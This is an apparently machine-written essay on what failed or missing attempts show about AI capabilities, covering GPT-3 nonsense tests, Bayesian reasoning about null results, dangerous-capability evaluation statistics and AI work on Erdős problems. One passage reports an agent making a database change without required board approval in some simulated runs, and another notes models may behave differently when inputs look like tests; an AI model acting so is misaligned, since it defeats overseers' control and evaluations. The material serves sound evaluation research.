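# Inferring what AI cannot do from the absence of attempts

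## What "no AI has done it" does and does not show

People often infer that AI cannot do something because no AI has done it yet. That inference can be sound when many skilled people have given a current model the task, helped it as well as they could and checked its answers fairly, because their lack of any success is then evidence about the model. But if nobody has tried the task, the lack of success is evidence only about what people have found worth trying. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and blame every failure on the tester, so that no failure ever counts. An episode that began in July 2020 includes both mistakes.

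### GPT-3 and the nonsense questions

The software engineer Kevin Lacker tested GPT-3 in *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, just after OpenAI had opened limited access to it. GPT-3 is a language model that learned from a large body of internet text to predict what comes next, so it continues whatever passage, or prompt, a user supplies. Lacker used OpenAI's suggested prompt for questions and answers, which consisted of five factual questions with their answers, and added his own questions. GPT-3 did well on questions about presidents and highways, but it also answered that the sun has one eye and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. Lacker thought GPT-3 did not quite know how to call a question nonsense. He added that the default prompt contained no example of a nonsense question and that other prompts changed the results.

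Nick Cammarata of OpenAI had found one such prompt. It described a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and replies "yo be real" to nonsense, then gave two examples. With this prompt, GPT-3 rejected the kind of nonsense questions it had answered before. In *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*, Arram Sabeti added more examples to the prompt. GPT-3 then rejected 14 of 15 nonsense questions and accepted 29 of 36 sensible ones. Most of the sensible questions it rejected were ones nobody could expect it to answer, such as one about a stranger's email password. Sabeti separately tried eight more sensible questions worded like the nonsense examples in the prompt, and GPT-3 rejected six, including how to spackle a wall and why Hawaii has so many rainbows.

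Two years later the original inference reappeared in a stronger form. In June 2022 The Economist published *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, an essay in which the cognitive scientist reported that GPT-3 had given a date for the second transport of Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge. He called such answers "cluelessly clueless" and concluded that there were no concepts behind them. Within ten days "rictic", a user of the forum LessWrong, had replied with a version of the yo-be-real prompt in a thread titled *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*. Some readers thought this settled the matter, including one who wanted The Economist to print a correction.

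Ernest Davis (2022), a computer scientist at New York University, suspected that with the new prompt GPT-3 was mostly separating ordinary questions from unusual ones, rather than sense from nonsense. He reran the test with a third permitted answer, "I don't know", and three worked examples. GPT-3 replied "yo be real" when he asked whether there are as many Muses as planets, and again when he asked whether any Dutch landscape painting is within a mile of a hot dog stand. Both questions are odd but make sense. It replied "I don't know" when he asked whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet. Davis judged the performance better than chance, on a very small sample, but "certainly not reliable".

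GPT-3's nonsense answers had not shown that it was unable to tell nonsense from sense, because the prompts never asked it to. Nor did its rejections show that it could, since a system that rejects anything strange would produce many of the same ones. A commenter on the LessWrong thread pointed out that announcing that some questions are nonsense makes the task easier. The commenter guessed that this raises the model's starting probability of nonsense from perhaps one in 10,000 to one in three, after which simple cues may be enough, such as words from unrelated fields in one sentence. The difference appears to matter, because GPT-3 rejected 2 of 26 sensible questions in Sabeti's counts, even excluding the unknowable ones. If one question in a thousand were nonsense, that rate would give roughly 80 wrong rejections for every right one.

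Others ran further tests after Davis. When another user of the thread posted a run full of bad rejections, the writer Gwern Branwen repeated the questions with different sampling settings, the rules by which software picks among a model's likely continuations. Most of the bad rejections disappeared, though GPT-3 now rejected the question of whether ten elephants fit in a Tesla. By the end of 2022, commenters were reporting that ChatGPT, a later model, handled Hofstadter's examples with no special prompt. Those reports don't establish what GPT-3 could do. But Hofstadter had imagined that networks connected to vision, hearing and physical action might eventually recognise absurd inputs, and a text-only system did so in about six months.

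### Arguing from an absence

A few definitions help distinguish such cases. A model's *capability* at a task is what it would do reliably if someone set it the task and helped it to try, within a stated budget of money, computing or time. An *attempt* is a run in which someone sets the task and makes an effort that could plausibly succeed. A *null result* is an attempt, or a set of attempts, that produces no success. An *untried task* has no known attempts, so there is no null result to interpret. *Elicitation* is getting a model to perform at its best, through prompts, tools, repeated runs or further training. Cammarata's prelude was elicitation that took little effort, and he told Sabeti that he had not tried many prompts. Lacker's run barely counts as an attempt at recognising nonsense.

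"No AI has done it" can be true either because AI has tried and failed or because no AI has tried. Concluding that AI cannot do a task because none has tried it is an argument from ignorance, which treats a claim as false because nobody has shown it to be true, or as true because nobody has shown it to be false. Brown and Key (2019) give an example of the second form in *You look but do not find*. Senator Joseph McCarthy reportedly justified naming a man as a communist on the ground that the files held nothing to disprove it. Someone who claims that a model has hidden abilities because no test has ruled them out makes the same mistake.

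Brown and Key mainly argue against the slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. A person who looks along a bookshelf for a set of keys and sees only books may conclude that the keys are elsewhere. Astronomers were right to give up on Vulcan, a supposed planet disturbing Mercury's orbit, after repeated searches found nothing. In both cases the method was sound, and the searchers could expect to find the thing if it was there. The more likely a search was to find something that was there, the more an empty result lowers the probability that it is there, and a search that would have found nothing either way leaves that probability unchanged.

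In their most contentious example, they argue that fish feel no pain because nobody has found in fish the neural circuitry that pain requires in other vertebrates. Their critics reply that another part of the fish brain might serve the same function. As in most disputes about what a model cannot do, the two sides could agree entirely about what can be inferred from an absence and still disagree about whether anyone has searched in the right place.

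The search is unusually hard to finish with language models. Gwern wrote that "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence," a line that a MetaFilter discussion, *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* (2020), was already quoting on 18 July of that year. Sampling means drawing an output from the model. To claim that a model knows something is to claim that some prompt and some settings will bring the knowledge out. One success establishes this, but a failure rules out only the prompt and settings that were used, and there are endlessly many others. *GPT-3* (2020), another of Sabeti's posts, makes the same point about failed tasks. Gwern also had practical grounds, because in nearly every case where GPT-3 had seemed to fail, he eventually found a prompt that worked.

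A success is stronger evidence that an AI can do a task than a failure is that it can't, but a single right answer can also come from luck, memory of the test, or something the prompt gave away. Failures don't prove inability, but they can still be useful evidence. If fifty varied prompts from people who are good at writing prompts all fail, anyone should think it less likely that the AI can do the task.

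In 1950, Alan Turing addressed the broader inference that machines will never do what they have not yet done. His opponents granted that machines might do many things but held that none would ever, for example, fall in love, enjoy strawberries and cream, or do something really new. Turing observed that they usually offered no support for this, and he guessed that they were generalizing from the thousands of machines they had seen in their lives. Those machines were ugly, and each served a narrow purpose and was useless for a slightly different one, so people concluded, largely without noticing, that machines must be like that. Turing traced many of these limits to the very small storage of the machines of the time. He compared the reasoning to that of English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

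Induction is a good way to reason, but Turing objected that the sample was too small. GPT-3 under its default prompt was also a small sample, since it covered one model and one way of asking. A task can also go untried for good reasons unrelated to its difficulty. Turing thought someone might get a machine to enjoy strawberries, for example, but that it would be idiotic to try.

Turing was similarly careful with Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1842 that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a design for a mechanical computer, had no pretensions to originate anything. He agreed that her evidence gave her no reason to think otherwise. But the Engine might still have been able to originate things, because a universal computer with enough storage and speed can mimic any other digital machine, including any that can originate things. None of this shows that machines can do X, only that people who said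 they never could had weaker evidence than they supposed.

### What "can" means for a model

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, what someone does on a given occasion. Harding and Sharadin's *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* applies this distinction to language models, using the example of a man who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He makes mistakes in a badly lit room, but nobody would say he has lost the ability. A model can likewise fail because of its prompt, sampling settings or surrounding software, even when it has the ability.

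This suggests a simple analysis, that a model can do a task if it does so reliably under at least some conditions. Harding and Sharadin take this to be the working assumption of most practitioners. But the analysis counts coincidental successes as abilities. Suppose the prompt orders the model to output 57 whatever the question, and the question is 23 plus 34. The output is correct, but the model hasn't done any addition. Kevin could likewise score perfectly on a set of vases whose labels he had memorised. Harding and Sharadin mention a real case, in which GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard collection of cause-and-effect pairs.

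Their remedy adapts an old proposal from philosophical work on human abilities, that a person can do something if they would do it on trying. In their version, the conditional analysis of model abilities, a model has a capability if, under some set of conditions, its output reliably succeeds when that output is best explained by the model's being directed at the task. "Directed at the task" replaces "trying" and requires no view about whether models have wills. Their behavioural test for it is whether the output changes when something relevant to the task changes and stays the same when something irrelevant does. If a model is adding, replacing 23 with 24 changes its answer, but writing "plus" in place of the symbol does not. The model told to print 57 fails the first check because its answer stays the same when the numbers change.

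Under this protocol, a tester asks the model many questions under several sets of conditions, discards outputs not directed at the task, and checks whether the model reliably succeeds on the rest under at least one set of conditions.

Under Lacker's prompt, the best explanation of GPT-3's answers to nonsense questions is that it was continuing a text in which every question receives a factual-sounding reply. Those outputs were not attempts to spot nonsense, so the protocol discards them. Davis's rerun, in effect, applies the behavioural test to the other side's evidence. He chose questions for which oddness and meaninglessness did not coincide, and some of the replies depended on whether the question was odd rather than whether it was meaningless. To that extent, the earlier correct rejections were not attempts to recognise nonsense either, so both sides had less evidence about GPT-3 than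 they thought.

Philosophers have long objected to this analysis because a person might be sure to succeed if she tried and yet be unable to try. Harding and Sharadin give an equivalent example for models, in which training is so effective that no prompt gets the model to attempt hate speech. It may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but most people would say that the training had removed the ability. To fix this, they suggest requiring that the model have some real probability of taking an action that would lead to success. They also doubt that existing training goes this far. They think training on human feedback mostly changes how often a model tries to do harmful things and leaves the underlying ability in place.

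A negative verdict is also hard to establish. Under the protocol, a model lacks the capability if *no* set of conditions works, but a tester can try only some of them, so Gwern's asymmetry still holds under this more careful definition. This is one reason to include a budget in the definition of capability. Without a limit, the permitted help could include months of retraining, at which point the tester is arguably working on a different model. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) similarly distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which a model acquires only through training.

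A claim that a model can do a task "reliably" also needs to specify a success rate. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts tasks by a model's chance of solving them with a given amount of computation. The model solves some tasks dependably, has effectively no chance of solving others, and succeeds erratically on those in between, where a lucky guess is easy to mistake for a skill. The success rate to require depends on the purpose. An accountant wants a model that adds correctly nearly every time, while Harding and Sharadin note that even a single situation in which a model produces a dangerous output may be cause for concern.

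Even a genuine failure may not show which ability is missing. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a paper on models that take images as well as text, proposes testing each task three ways: unaided, with correct answers to the preliminary steps, and with wrong ones. If a model fails unaided but succeeds when given the correct answers, the weakness lies in a preliminary step.

### The five links

A capability appears in the public record only after several steps have happened in turn, so the lack of a recorded success is evidence against the capability only to the extent that all those steps took place. The record looks the same whichever step was missed. Anyone who excuses a failure should likewise be able to say which step was missed.

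1. Someone set the task. Harding and Sharadin observe that most capabilities of interest have no benchmark, the standard set of questions by which researchers compare models, because benchmarks take effort to build. People then guess from performance on other tests.

2. Enough effort went in. GPT-3 at first rejected the question of how a computer hard drive works. Sabeti noticed that both questions in the prompt that began with "How" were nonsense, added two sensible ones, and the problem went away. A tester who stopped after the first reply would have recorded a failure.

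3. The model tried. A refusal is not a failed attempt, and neither is a fluent continuation of the wrong kind of text. A tester has to read the outputs to find this out, since a score of zero looks the same in every case.

4. The test could register success. GPT-4 once appeared to get worse at a coding task between updates; according to Harding and Sharadin, the grading had tripped over a superficial change in how the model formatted its code. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists ambiguous wording and faults in reading the answer among the reasons to treat a single failed item as an observation and to hold off on a diagnosis.

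5. Someone reported the result, with enough detail to use. Davis printed every question he ran with his prompt. A commenter on the LessWrong thread complained that articles displaying GPT-3's mistakes almost never gave the settings or the whole prompt, and without those a reader cannot tell a null result from a task that nobody properly tried. Successes go unreported too, in which case "no AI has done it" is simply false and nobody outside is in a position to know.

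## How much a failed or missing attempt should change a belief

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that current models can do a certain task, then searches the record and finds no success. Their confidence should fall further the more likely the record was to contain a success if models can do the task. Let p be the prior probability that models can do the task, a the chance that anyone made a serious attempt, and d the chance that a serious attempt with a capable model would succeed and be recorded.

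If the capability exists, a success reaches the record with probability ad, so the record stays empty with probability 1 − ad. If the capability doesn't exist, the record stays empty for certain, leaving aside false reports of success. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, takes the probability that the capability exists and the record is empty, and divides it by the total probability that the record is empty. The new belief is

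p(1 − ad) / (p(1 − ad) + 1 − p).

In both of these examples, the belief starts at 50% (p = 0.5). For an obscure task, the chance that somebody tried might be 5% (a = 0.05), and the chance that a good attempt would have worked might be 50% (d = 0.5). The belief then falls to 49.4%. If somebody certainly tried (a = 1) and a good attempt would have worked 90% of the time (d = 0.9), the belief falls to 9.1%.

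The formula is simpler in odds, the probability for divided by the probability against. An empty record multiplies the odds by 1 − ad. This is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the capability is present divided by its probability if the capability is absent. A ratio of 1 is no evidence. Because a and d multiply, a small value of either makes an empty record nearly uninformative. With a = 0.05, even a flawless attempt (d = 1) would lower the belief only from 50% to 48.7%, so it is more useful to find out whether anybody tried than to argue about how good the testers are. If somebody did try, and d is still 0.5, the belief falls to 33%.

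Stanley (2026), in *Evidence of absence*, gives an example in which one bag in a hundred holds a black ball and 99 white ones, and the other bags hold 100 white balls each. Someone picks a bag and draws 99 balls, all white. That result is 100 times as likely if the bag has no black ball, so the probability that it has one drops from 1% to about 0.01%. Downey, in *Absence of Evidence*, gets the same ratio for unicorns, reasoning that people have explored most of the world's land and would by now have had a 99% chance of finding unicorns if they existed. Downey's 99% is a guess, unlike Stanley's figures, which come from counting balls, and estimates about AI are usually guesses too.

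Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, hold that the textbook arguments from ignorance are weak rather than unsound. For the obscure task above, for example, the empty record lowers the probability that AI can do it, but only by about half a percentage point.

### Measuring how much anyone has looked

Radio astronomers also have difficulty putting numbers on a and d. By 2018 they had been searching for signals from extraterrestrial intelligence, on and off, for nearly 60 years without finding any, and some writers took this as a reason to stop. Wright, Kanodia and Lubar (2018), in *How Much SETI Has Been Done?*, calculated how much searching astronomers had actually done.

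"How Much SETI Has Been Done?" lists the properties of a signal that affect whether a telescope would detect it, including its strength, frequency, bandwidth, distance, direction and how often it repeats. The paper sets limits on each, counting only transmitters at least as powerful as the Arecibo planetary radar, for instance, and no farther away than roughly the centre of the galaxy. These limits enclose an eight-dimensional volume, and past searches for alien signals had covered about 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ of it. If the volume were the Earth's oceans, astronomers would have examined some 8,000 litres, less than a small swimming pool holds.

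The fraction searched depends on the limits, and Wright and colleagues admit that they chose some of theirs rather arbitrarily. An earlier estimate by Jill Tarter and colleagues, described in *The radio search for technosignatures in the decade 2020-2030* (2019), ran from 5 × 10⁻²⁶ to 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁸, depending on whether a transmitter lasts 100 years or 3 billion. Even the largest value is tiny. The fraction searched is also not quite the d of the formula, because the chance of detecting a signal rises with the number of signals. If signals were scattered evenly through the volume, there would have to be about 10¹⁷ or 10¹⁸ of them before the astronomers could have expected to detect one.

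Still, one empty search, a survey of 692 stars, ruled out continuous narrowband transmitters near those stars, above about 5 × 10¹² watts and between 1.1 and 1.9 gigahertz, at the time of the observations. It did not rule out megawatt beacons spaced only 0.27 parsecs apart, about a fifth of the distance from the Sun to the nearest star. A tester could likewise report an AI null result by naming the model, prompts, tools, number of runs and budget that the failures cover. The result would not cover approaches that no tester thought of, just as the astronomers' searches did not cover signals encoded in unforeseen ways.

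### Repeated runs

A model's output varies from run to run, so testers often run it many times on the same task. If each of k runs succeeds independently with probability q, then all of them fail with probability (1 − q)ᵏ, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. This last probability is d for a tester who makes k runs and reports the result.

One failed run is often too little evidence that an AI can't do something. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, ran AI agents on simulated company databases, with a fresh copy for each run, and checked the databases afterwards for damage. In one task, an agent had to wait for a board's approval before making a change. Claude Opus 4.6 went ahead without approval in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, a single run would miss the behaviour 84% of the time, and it would take 18 runs to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. Khurdi was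 looking for misbehaviour, but the same arithmetic applies to tests of skill.

One can also start from the failures and ask how high q could still be. The usual answer is the rate at which n failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time, which means solving (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small q the logarithm of 1 − q is close to −q, so q is about 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations to use this rule when they had more than 30 patients. The exact bound, given in *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026), is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 100 failures it is 2.95%, compared with 3% from the approximation.

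A 95% upper bound of 3% means that any higher success rate would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 3%, because a belief about the rate also requires a prior. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using the upper bound as a cautious estimate can backfire in later calculations. Someone who sees no successes in 100 runs and takes 3% as the estimate will predict three successes in the next 100.

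How much a failure should change a belief also depends on how low a success rate still counts as ability. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) describes 32 runs of GPT-5 on a benchmark of hard mathematics problems whose answers are almost impossible to guess. A single run solved 29% of the problems, and all 32 together solved 46%. Doubling the runs from one to two added 5.4 percentage points, but doubling them from 16 to 32 added only 1.5. Epoch then picked ten unsolved problems at random and ran GPT-5 another 100 times on each, and it solved none of them.

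By the 3/n rule, GPT-5's success rate on each of those ten problems was probably below 3%. But Epoch points out that a problem might take ten steps, each of which the model gets right half the time. The model would then succeed about once in 1,024 runs and need about 709 runs for an even chance of one success. A hundred failures are expected at that rate, so they lower a 50% belief in that rate only to about 48%. Whether such a model "can" solve the problem depends on the budget. With an automatic checker and money for 3,000 runs, it would solve the problem about 95% of the time.

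### Runs that fail together

So far we have assumed that every run has the same known chance of success. In practice the tester is unsure whether the method works at all, and that uncertainty applies to every run at once.

Suppose a model has a capability, but there is only a 30% chance that the tester's method can bring it out. If the method can, each run succeeds 20% of the time; otherwise, every run fails. If the tester uses the same method for 100 runs, there is a 70% chance that they all fail because the method never works. The other 30% adds almost nothing, because a working method would hardly ever fail 100 times. A capable model therefore produces 100 failures about 70% of the time, and seeing them lowers a 50% prior that the model has the capability only to 0.7/1.7, or about 41%. Treating the runs as independent, each with the average success rate of 6%, would wrongly put the probability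 of 100 failures at 0.94¹⁰⁰, or about 0.2%, and lower the same prior to 0.2%.

Most of that drop comes from the first ten failures, which bring the belief down to 42%. The next 90 runs lower it by only about one more point. They mainly establish that the method doesn't work on this model, and the cause could be either the method or the model.

The error comes from averaging the success rate before accounting for repeated attempts. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ, with an average rate for q, overstates the chance of at least one success in k attempts whenever the true rate varies. When they compared separate sessions of one small model on the same mathematics problem with the same settings, the remaining correlation was only about 0.0007. The correlation due to differences between problems was large, from 0.4 to 0.6 across several models and benchmarks,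 because some problems are much harder than others. Repeated runs on one problem are therefore close to independent, but they all share the same success rate, which the tester doesn't know.

This also explains why benchmark results improve slowly with more samples. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) fitted curves to the share of problems that a model solves at least once as the number of samples grows. According to *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), the chance that every sample fails shrinks exponentially on each problem, but a benchmark can contain so many problems with success rates near zero that the average improves much more slowly.

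It is hard to tell whether a run of failures comes from a method that works very rarely or from one that never works. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) shows why with two imaginary sets of tasks, both with an average success rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.1 between tries. In one set, enough runs would solve every task. In the other, nearly half the tasks have a success rate of exactly zero, so no number of runs would solve more than 53% of them. A common shortcut replaces the number of runs with a smaller "effective" number to account for the correlation. It predicts a limit of 65%, which is wrong for both sets. The shortcut is valid for estimating an average score, but not for estimating the chance that every run fails.

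The search for Air France flight 447, which crashed in the Atlantic in June 2009, shows the problems this kind of dependence can cause. After two years of failed searches, Stone, Keller and colleagues drew up a probability map of the sea floor, which they describe in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (2014). For each possible location, they multiplied the prior probability that the wreck was there by the chance that the searchers would have missed it, then rescaled the results to add up to one.

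In the first failure, aircraft and ships searched for floating debris for almost six days before finding any. Standard detection tables made such a long failure seem unlikely, so the team assumed a 70% chance that the search had been ineffective for some unknown reason and a 30% chance that it had gone as the tables implied. The chance of a miss was then 0.7 plus 0.3 times the tables' chance of a miss, which has the same form as the example above.

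The team put more trust in the next search, in which ships had listened for 31 days for the acoustic beacons on the two flight recorders. It estimated a 77% chance that ships passing close enough would have heard at least one beacon. That estimate allowed for crash damage and for the likelihood that if one beacon was damaged, the other was too. The wreck was in an area the ships had covered thoroughly, so both beacons had apparently failed. The one that investigators later tested gave no signal even on a full battery. Because the team had doubts, it had also drawn a second map that assumed neither beacon worked. The wreck lay in a high-probability part of that map, and searchers found it in April 2011 after a week.

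The sonar searches of 2009 and 2010 were easier to interpret because the sonar had picked up objects as small as oil drums on the sea floor. Those detections were a *positive control*, a test known to be passable that shows the method would have detected success. Nobody had a comparable check that there was a working beacon to hear.

If shared flaws are the problem, a tester should divide the runs among different methods. In the example, suppose the tester runs ten methods ten times each, and each method independently has a 30% chance of being one that can work. If all 100 runs fail, the 50% prior falls to about 4%, compared with 41% for 100 runs of one method. Real methods are rarely so independent, since the same people tend to devise them from the same ideas, so the correct figure will usually be higher than 4%.

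In Epoch AI's comparison, 32 runs of GPT-5 solved only one problem that no run of any other system had solved, while 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent solved 14 such problems. Epoch attributes the difference to web search, which no other system in the comparison had. More runs of the same model do sometimes help, though. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes ten extra runs of a later model on the benchmark's hardest tier, one of which solved a problem that no model had solved before.

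### The evidential ceiling

Safety testers often want to know what they can conclude when a model gives no harmful answers to hundreds of harmful requests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, defines the *evidential ceiling* of a test as the largest factor by which a single result can shift the odds between "elevated risk" and "acceptable risk" within a fixed budget. In such a test, the strongest result in the model's favour is no harmful outputs at all.

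Kaur usually sets the acceptable rate of harmful outputs at half the elevated rate. If a test finds no harmful outputs, the likelihood ratio is the probability of that result at the elevated rate divided by its probability at the acceptable rate. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the elevated rate is 1 in 1,000 and the acceptable rate is 1 in 2,000, the ratio is (0.999/0.9995)⁵²⁰, or 0.77, so someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the rate was elevated would lower that to about 44%. If the rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the ratio is 0.07, and the same person would lower it to about 7%. The test is much less informative about the rarer harm because it would usually find no harmful outputs at either rate.

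The choice of hypotheses also matters. Comparing a rate of 1 in 1,000 with complete absence gives a ratio of 0.999⁵²⁰, or 0.59. This is stronger evidence, but it only lowers the 50% prior to 37%.

The number of prompts needed grows in inverse proportion to the rate. Kaur calculates how many clean results it takes to cut the odds of elevated risk by a given factor:

| Elevated rate | Halve the odds | Cut them tenfold | Cut them a hundredfold |
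|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

For any budget, then, there is a rate of harmful answers below which finding none cannot lower the odds enough. With 100,000 prompts, and a requirement only that the odds be halved, that rate is about 1.4 in 100,000. Below it, no fixed list of prompts within the budget is enough, however varied the prompts are. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular chemical or biological danger is that rare, since the real rates are mostly unknown. Whether a harm falls below the limit also depends on how testers grade the answers, since flagging borderline answers raises the measured rate.

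Kaur argues against the view that safety benchmarks are worthless, noting that when harm is fairly common, finding no harmful outputs is stronger evidence than finding one. With 520 prompts, this holds when the rate of harm is above about 1.3 in 1,000. The point is correct but easy to misread. At an elevated rate of 1 in 100, we would expect about five harmful outputs, so finding only one favours the safer hypothesis, just as finding none does.

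When the question is whether a model can produce a certain output at all, Kaur says that finding no successes is almost no evidence that it can't if successes would be very rare anyway, while one reproduced success is nearly decisive evidence that it can if false alarms are rare. How much a success shows also depends on how accurate the checker is. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* gives an example in which 1% of proposed findings are correct, and a checker accepts 90% of the correct ones and 1% of the wrong ones, so fewer than half of the accepted findings are correct.

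### Discrimination and sample size

A better method of attack can provide far more evidence than a longer list of prompts. Suppose a team of skilled attackers would get a harmful output from a risky model 90% of the time and from an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the odds that the model is risky start at 1:1, one failed attempt by the team lowers them to 1:9. In Kaur's comparison, a fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful output to match this, if the elevated rate of harmful outputs is 1 in 1,000.

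Kaur calls the gap between those two percentages "discrimination". A team that succeeds against 90% of risky models and 90% of acceptable ones learns nothing about risk from a failure. If it succeeds against only 85% of acceptable models, it still learns less from five failures than the first team learned from one. When the question is whether a capability exists and the grading is sound, the second percentage is close to zero, because testers can't elicit a capability the model lacks. The likelihood ratio is then about 1 − d again, and a tester only needs to know how often the method works on a capable model.

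To find out whether a method would reveal a capability that is present, Kaur recommends a positive control, which here is a reference model known to have the capability. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their methods succeed on them. The control can mislead if the model under test behaves differently when its input looks like a test.

Testers also have to count their trials correctly. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, has made one attempt. Kaur would count a second only if someone starts from scratch with a different operator or random seed. Fixed lists of prompts can also overstate the number of trials, because they often contain many variants of a few templates. If each template has 25 variants with a correlation of 0.1 between them, 100 prompts are equivalent to only about 29 independent ones.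 Kaur calls this correction rough, for much the same reason that the effective number of runs was misleading in the earlier example.

Even a fresh start with a new seed may not be independent enough. By Kaur's formula, five failures by the first team would cut the odds that the model is capable by a factor of about 59,000. But if there is a 5% chance that the approach cannot work on this particular model, then there is at least a 5% chance that every attempt on a capable model fails, however many are made, so the odds can fall by a factor of 20 at most.

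### A test for absence

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi turn the question into a formal hypothesis test in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. The tester picks a threshold, the success rate that would be cause for concern, and starts by assuming that the model reaches it. The tester concludes that the true rate is lower only if the model succeeds too few times to be consistent with that assumption. "Absent" here means "below the threshold", since no finite number of failures can show that a rate is exactly zero.

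If the threshold is a 1% success rate and the tester accepts a 5% risk of wrongly clearing a model, 299 runs without a success are enough to clear it. Because a single success fails the test, a model that succeeds on average once in 1,000 runs, well under the threshold, would still fail about a quarter of the time. A tester who wants to clear such a model at least 80% of the time has to allow one success, and then needs 473 runs.

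Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also propose a sequential version, which lets the tester stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. It uses a method Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, and *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* gives the formula. The tester keeps a running score, the logarithm of how many times more likely the results are at a success rate of 1 in 1,000 than at 1 in 100. In this example, each failure adds about 0.009 to the score and each success subtracts 2.3. The tester clears the model if the score reaches 2.77 and stops without clearing it if the score falls to −1.56. A model that never succeeds is cleared after 307 runs, about a third fewer than the 473 in the fixed plan. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi estimate that the sequential version reduces the number of runs by up to 40% on average when the capability is absent.

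Testing for several capabilities requires more runs for each one, because every test is another chance to clear a model wrongly. The simplest of Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's corrections divides the permitted risk among the tests. With ten capabilities and a total risk of 5%, each would need 528 clean runs at the 1% threshold instead of 299. When they applied their methods to published evaluations, they found that several widely cited ones had too few trials to support the policy claims based on them.

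All these figures assume independent trials with a single success rate, which depends on both the model and the method. If the tester uses a prompt that cannot work, even a capable model will fail every trial and so meet the 1% test.

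## Open mathematical problems: few attempts and unreported failures

A mathematical problem can stay open for fifty years without many people having tried to solve it. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left more than a thousand questions in his papers and letters, some with cash prizes. From late 2025 they became the main informal test of whether AI can do mathematical research. Generations of specialists had failed to solve some of them, but almost no one had worked on many of the others.

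### What "open" meant

In 2023 Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began collecting Erdős's problems on a website, at first for his own use. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, he hoped that modern techniques would solve the obscure ones and leave a core of hard ones. The site marks each problem as open or solved. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) quotes a rough definition of "open", which is that at least one professional mathematician had searched the internet for a published solution and not found one. A problem could therefore be marked open even if nobody since Erdős had tried to solve it.

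Those searches also missed many published solutions. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that its GPT-5 model had found published solutions to ten problems marked open. On Christmas morning Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate working with his friend Liam Price, posted an AI proof for Problem 333. He believed it was the first time a language model had resolved an Erdős problem entirely on its own. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper.

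Barreto and Price had only begun feeding batches of problems to GPT-5.2 that month. They learned not to mention that a problem was unsolved, because the model made little progress when they did. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) says that people first became interested in testing AI on the list of Erdős problems in early 2025, and that such efforts grew dramatically by the end of the year. The lack of AI solutions to open Erdős problems in summer 2025 mostly reflected how few people had tried.

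### Seven hundred problems in a week

From 2 to 9 December 2025, Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent, on all 700 problems that the site then marked as open. Aletheia checks its own proofs in ordinary language, and 212 responses passed this check as possibly correct. Mathematicians then graded those responses and found 137 fundamentally wrong, 63 technically correct, and 12 too ambiguous to mark either way, for instance because the question was open-ended.

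Fifty of the 63 answers were still no use because they addressed a version of the question that Erdős did not intend, often a trivial one. Sometimes the website or Erdős's own paper had misstated the problem, but more often Aletheia had misinterpreted a technical term because nobody had given it the site's definitions. The other 13 answered the intended questions correctly. For five of these, Aletheia had found a solution in the literature. For another three, it had worked out a solution that people later found in print. The remaining five seemed new, though three of them settled only one part of a multi-part problem.

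The team once counted nine new solutions, but the number fell to five as they and outside experts found earlier work. Checking whether a solution already existed took them longer than checking whether it was correct. They think it plausible that other mathematicians had long known the remaining five too, but never thought them worth publishing.

Feng and colleagues conclude that these problems had stayed open because of "obscurity rather than difficulty". An offhand remark in a 1981 paper answers Problem 1089, though its authors seem not to have known that Erdős had posed the question. Problem 397 is a variant of a question from a 2012 test for choosing China's olympiad team. The team's experts judged that none of the five new solutions would make a research paper by itself, and the right specialist could have solved any of the five problems easily.

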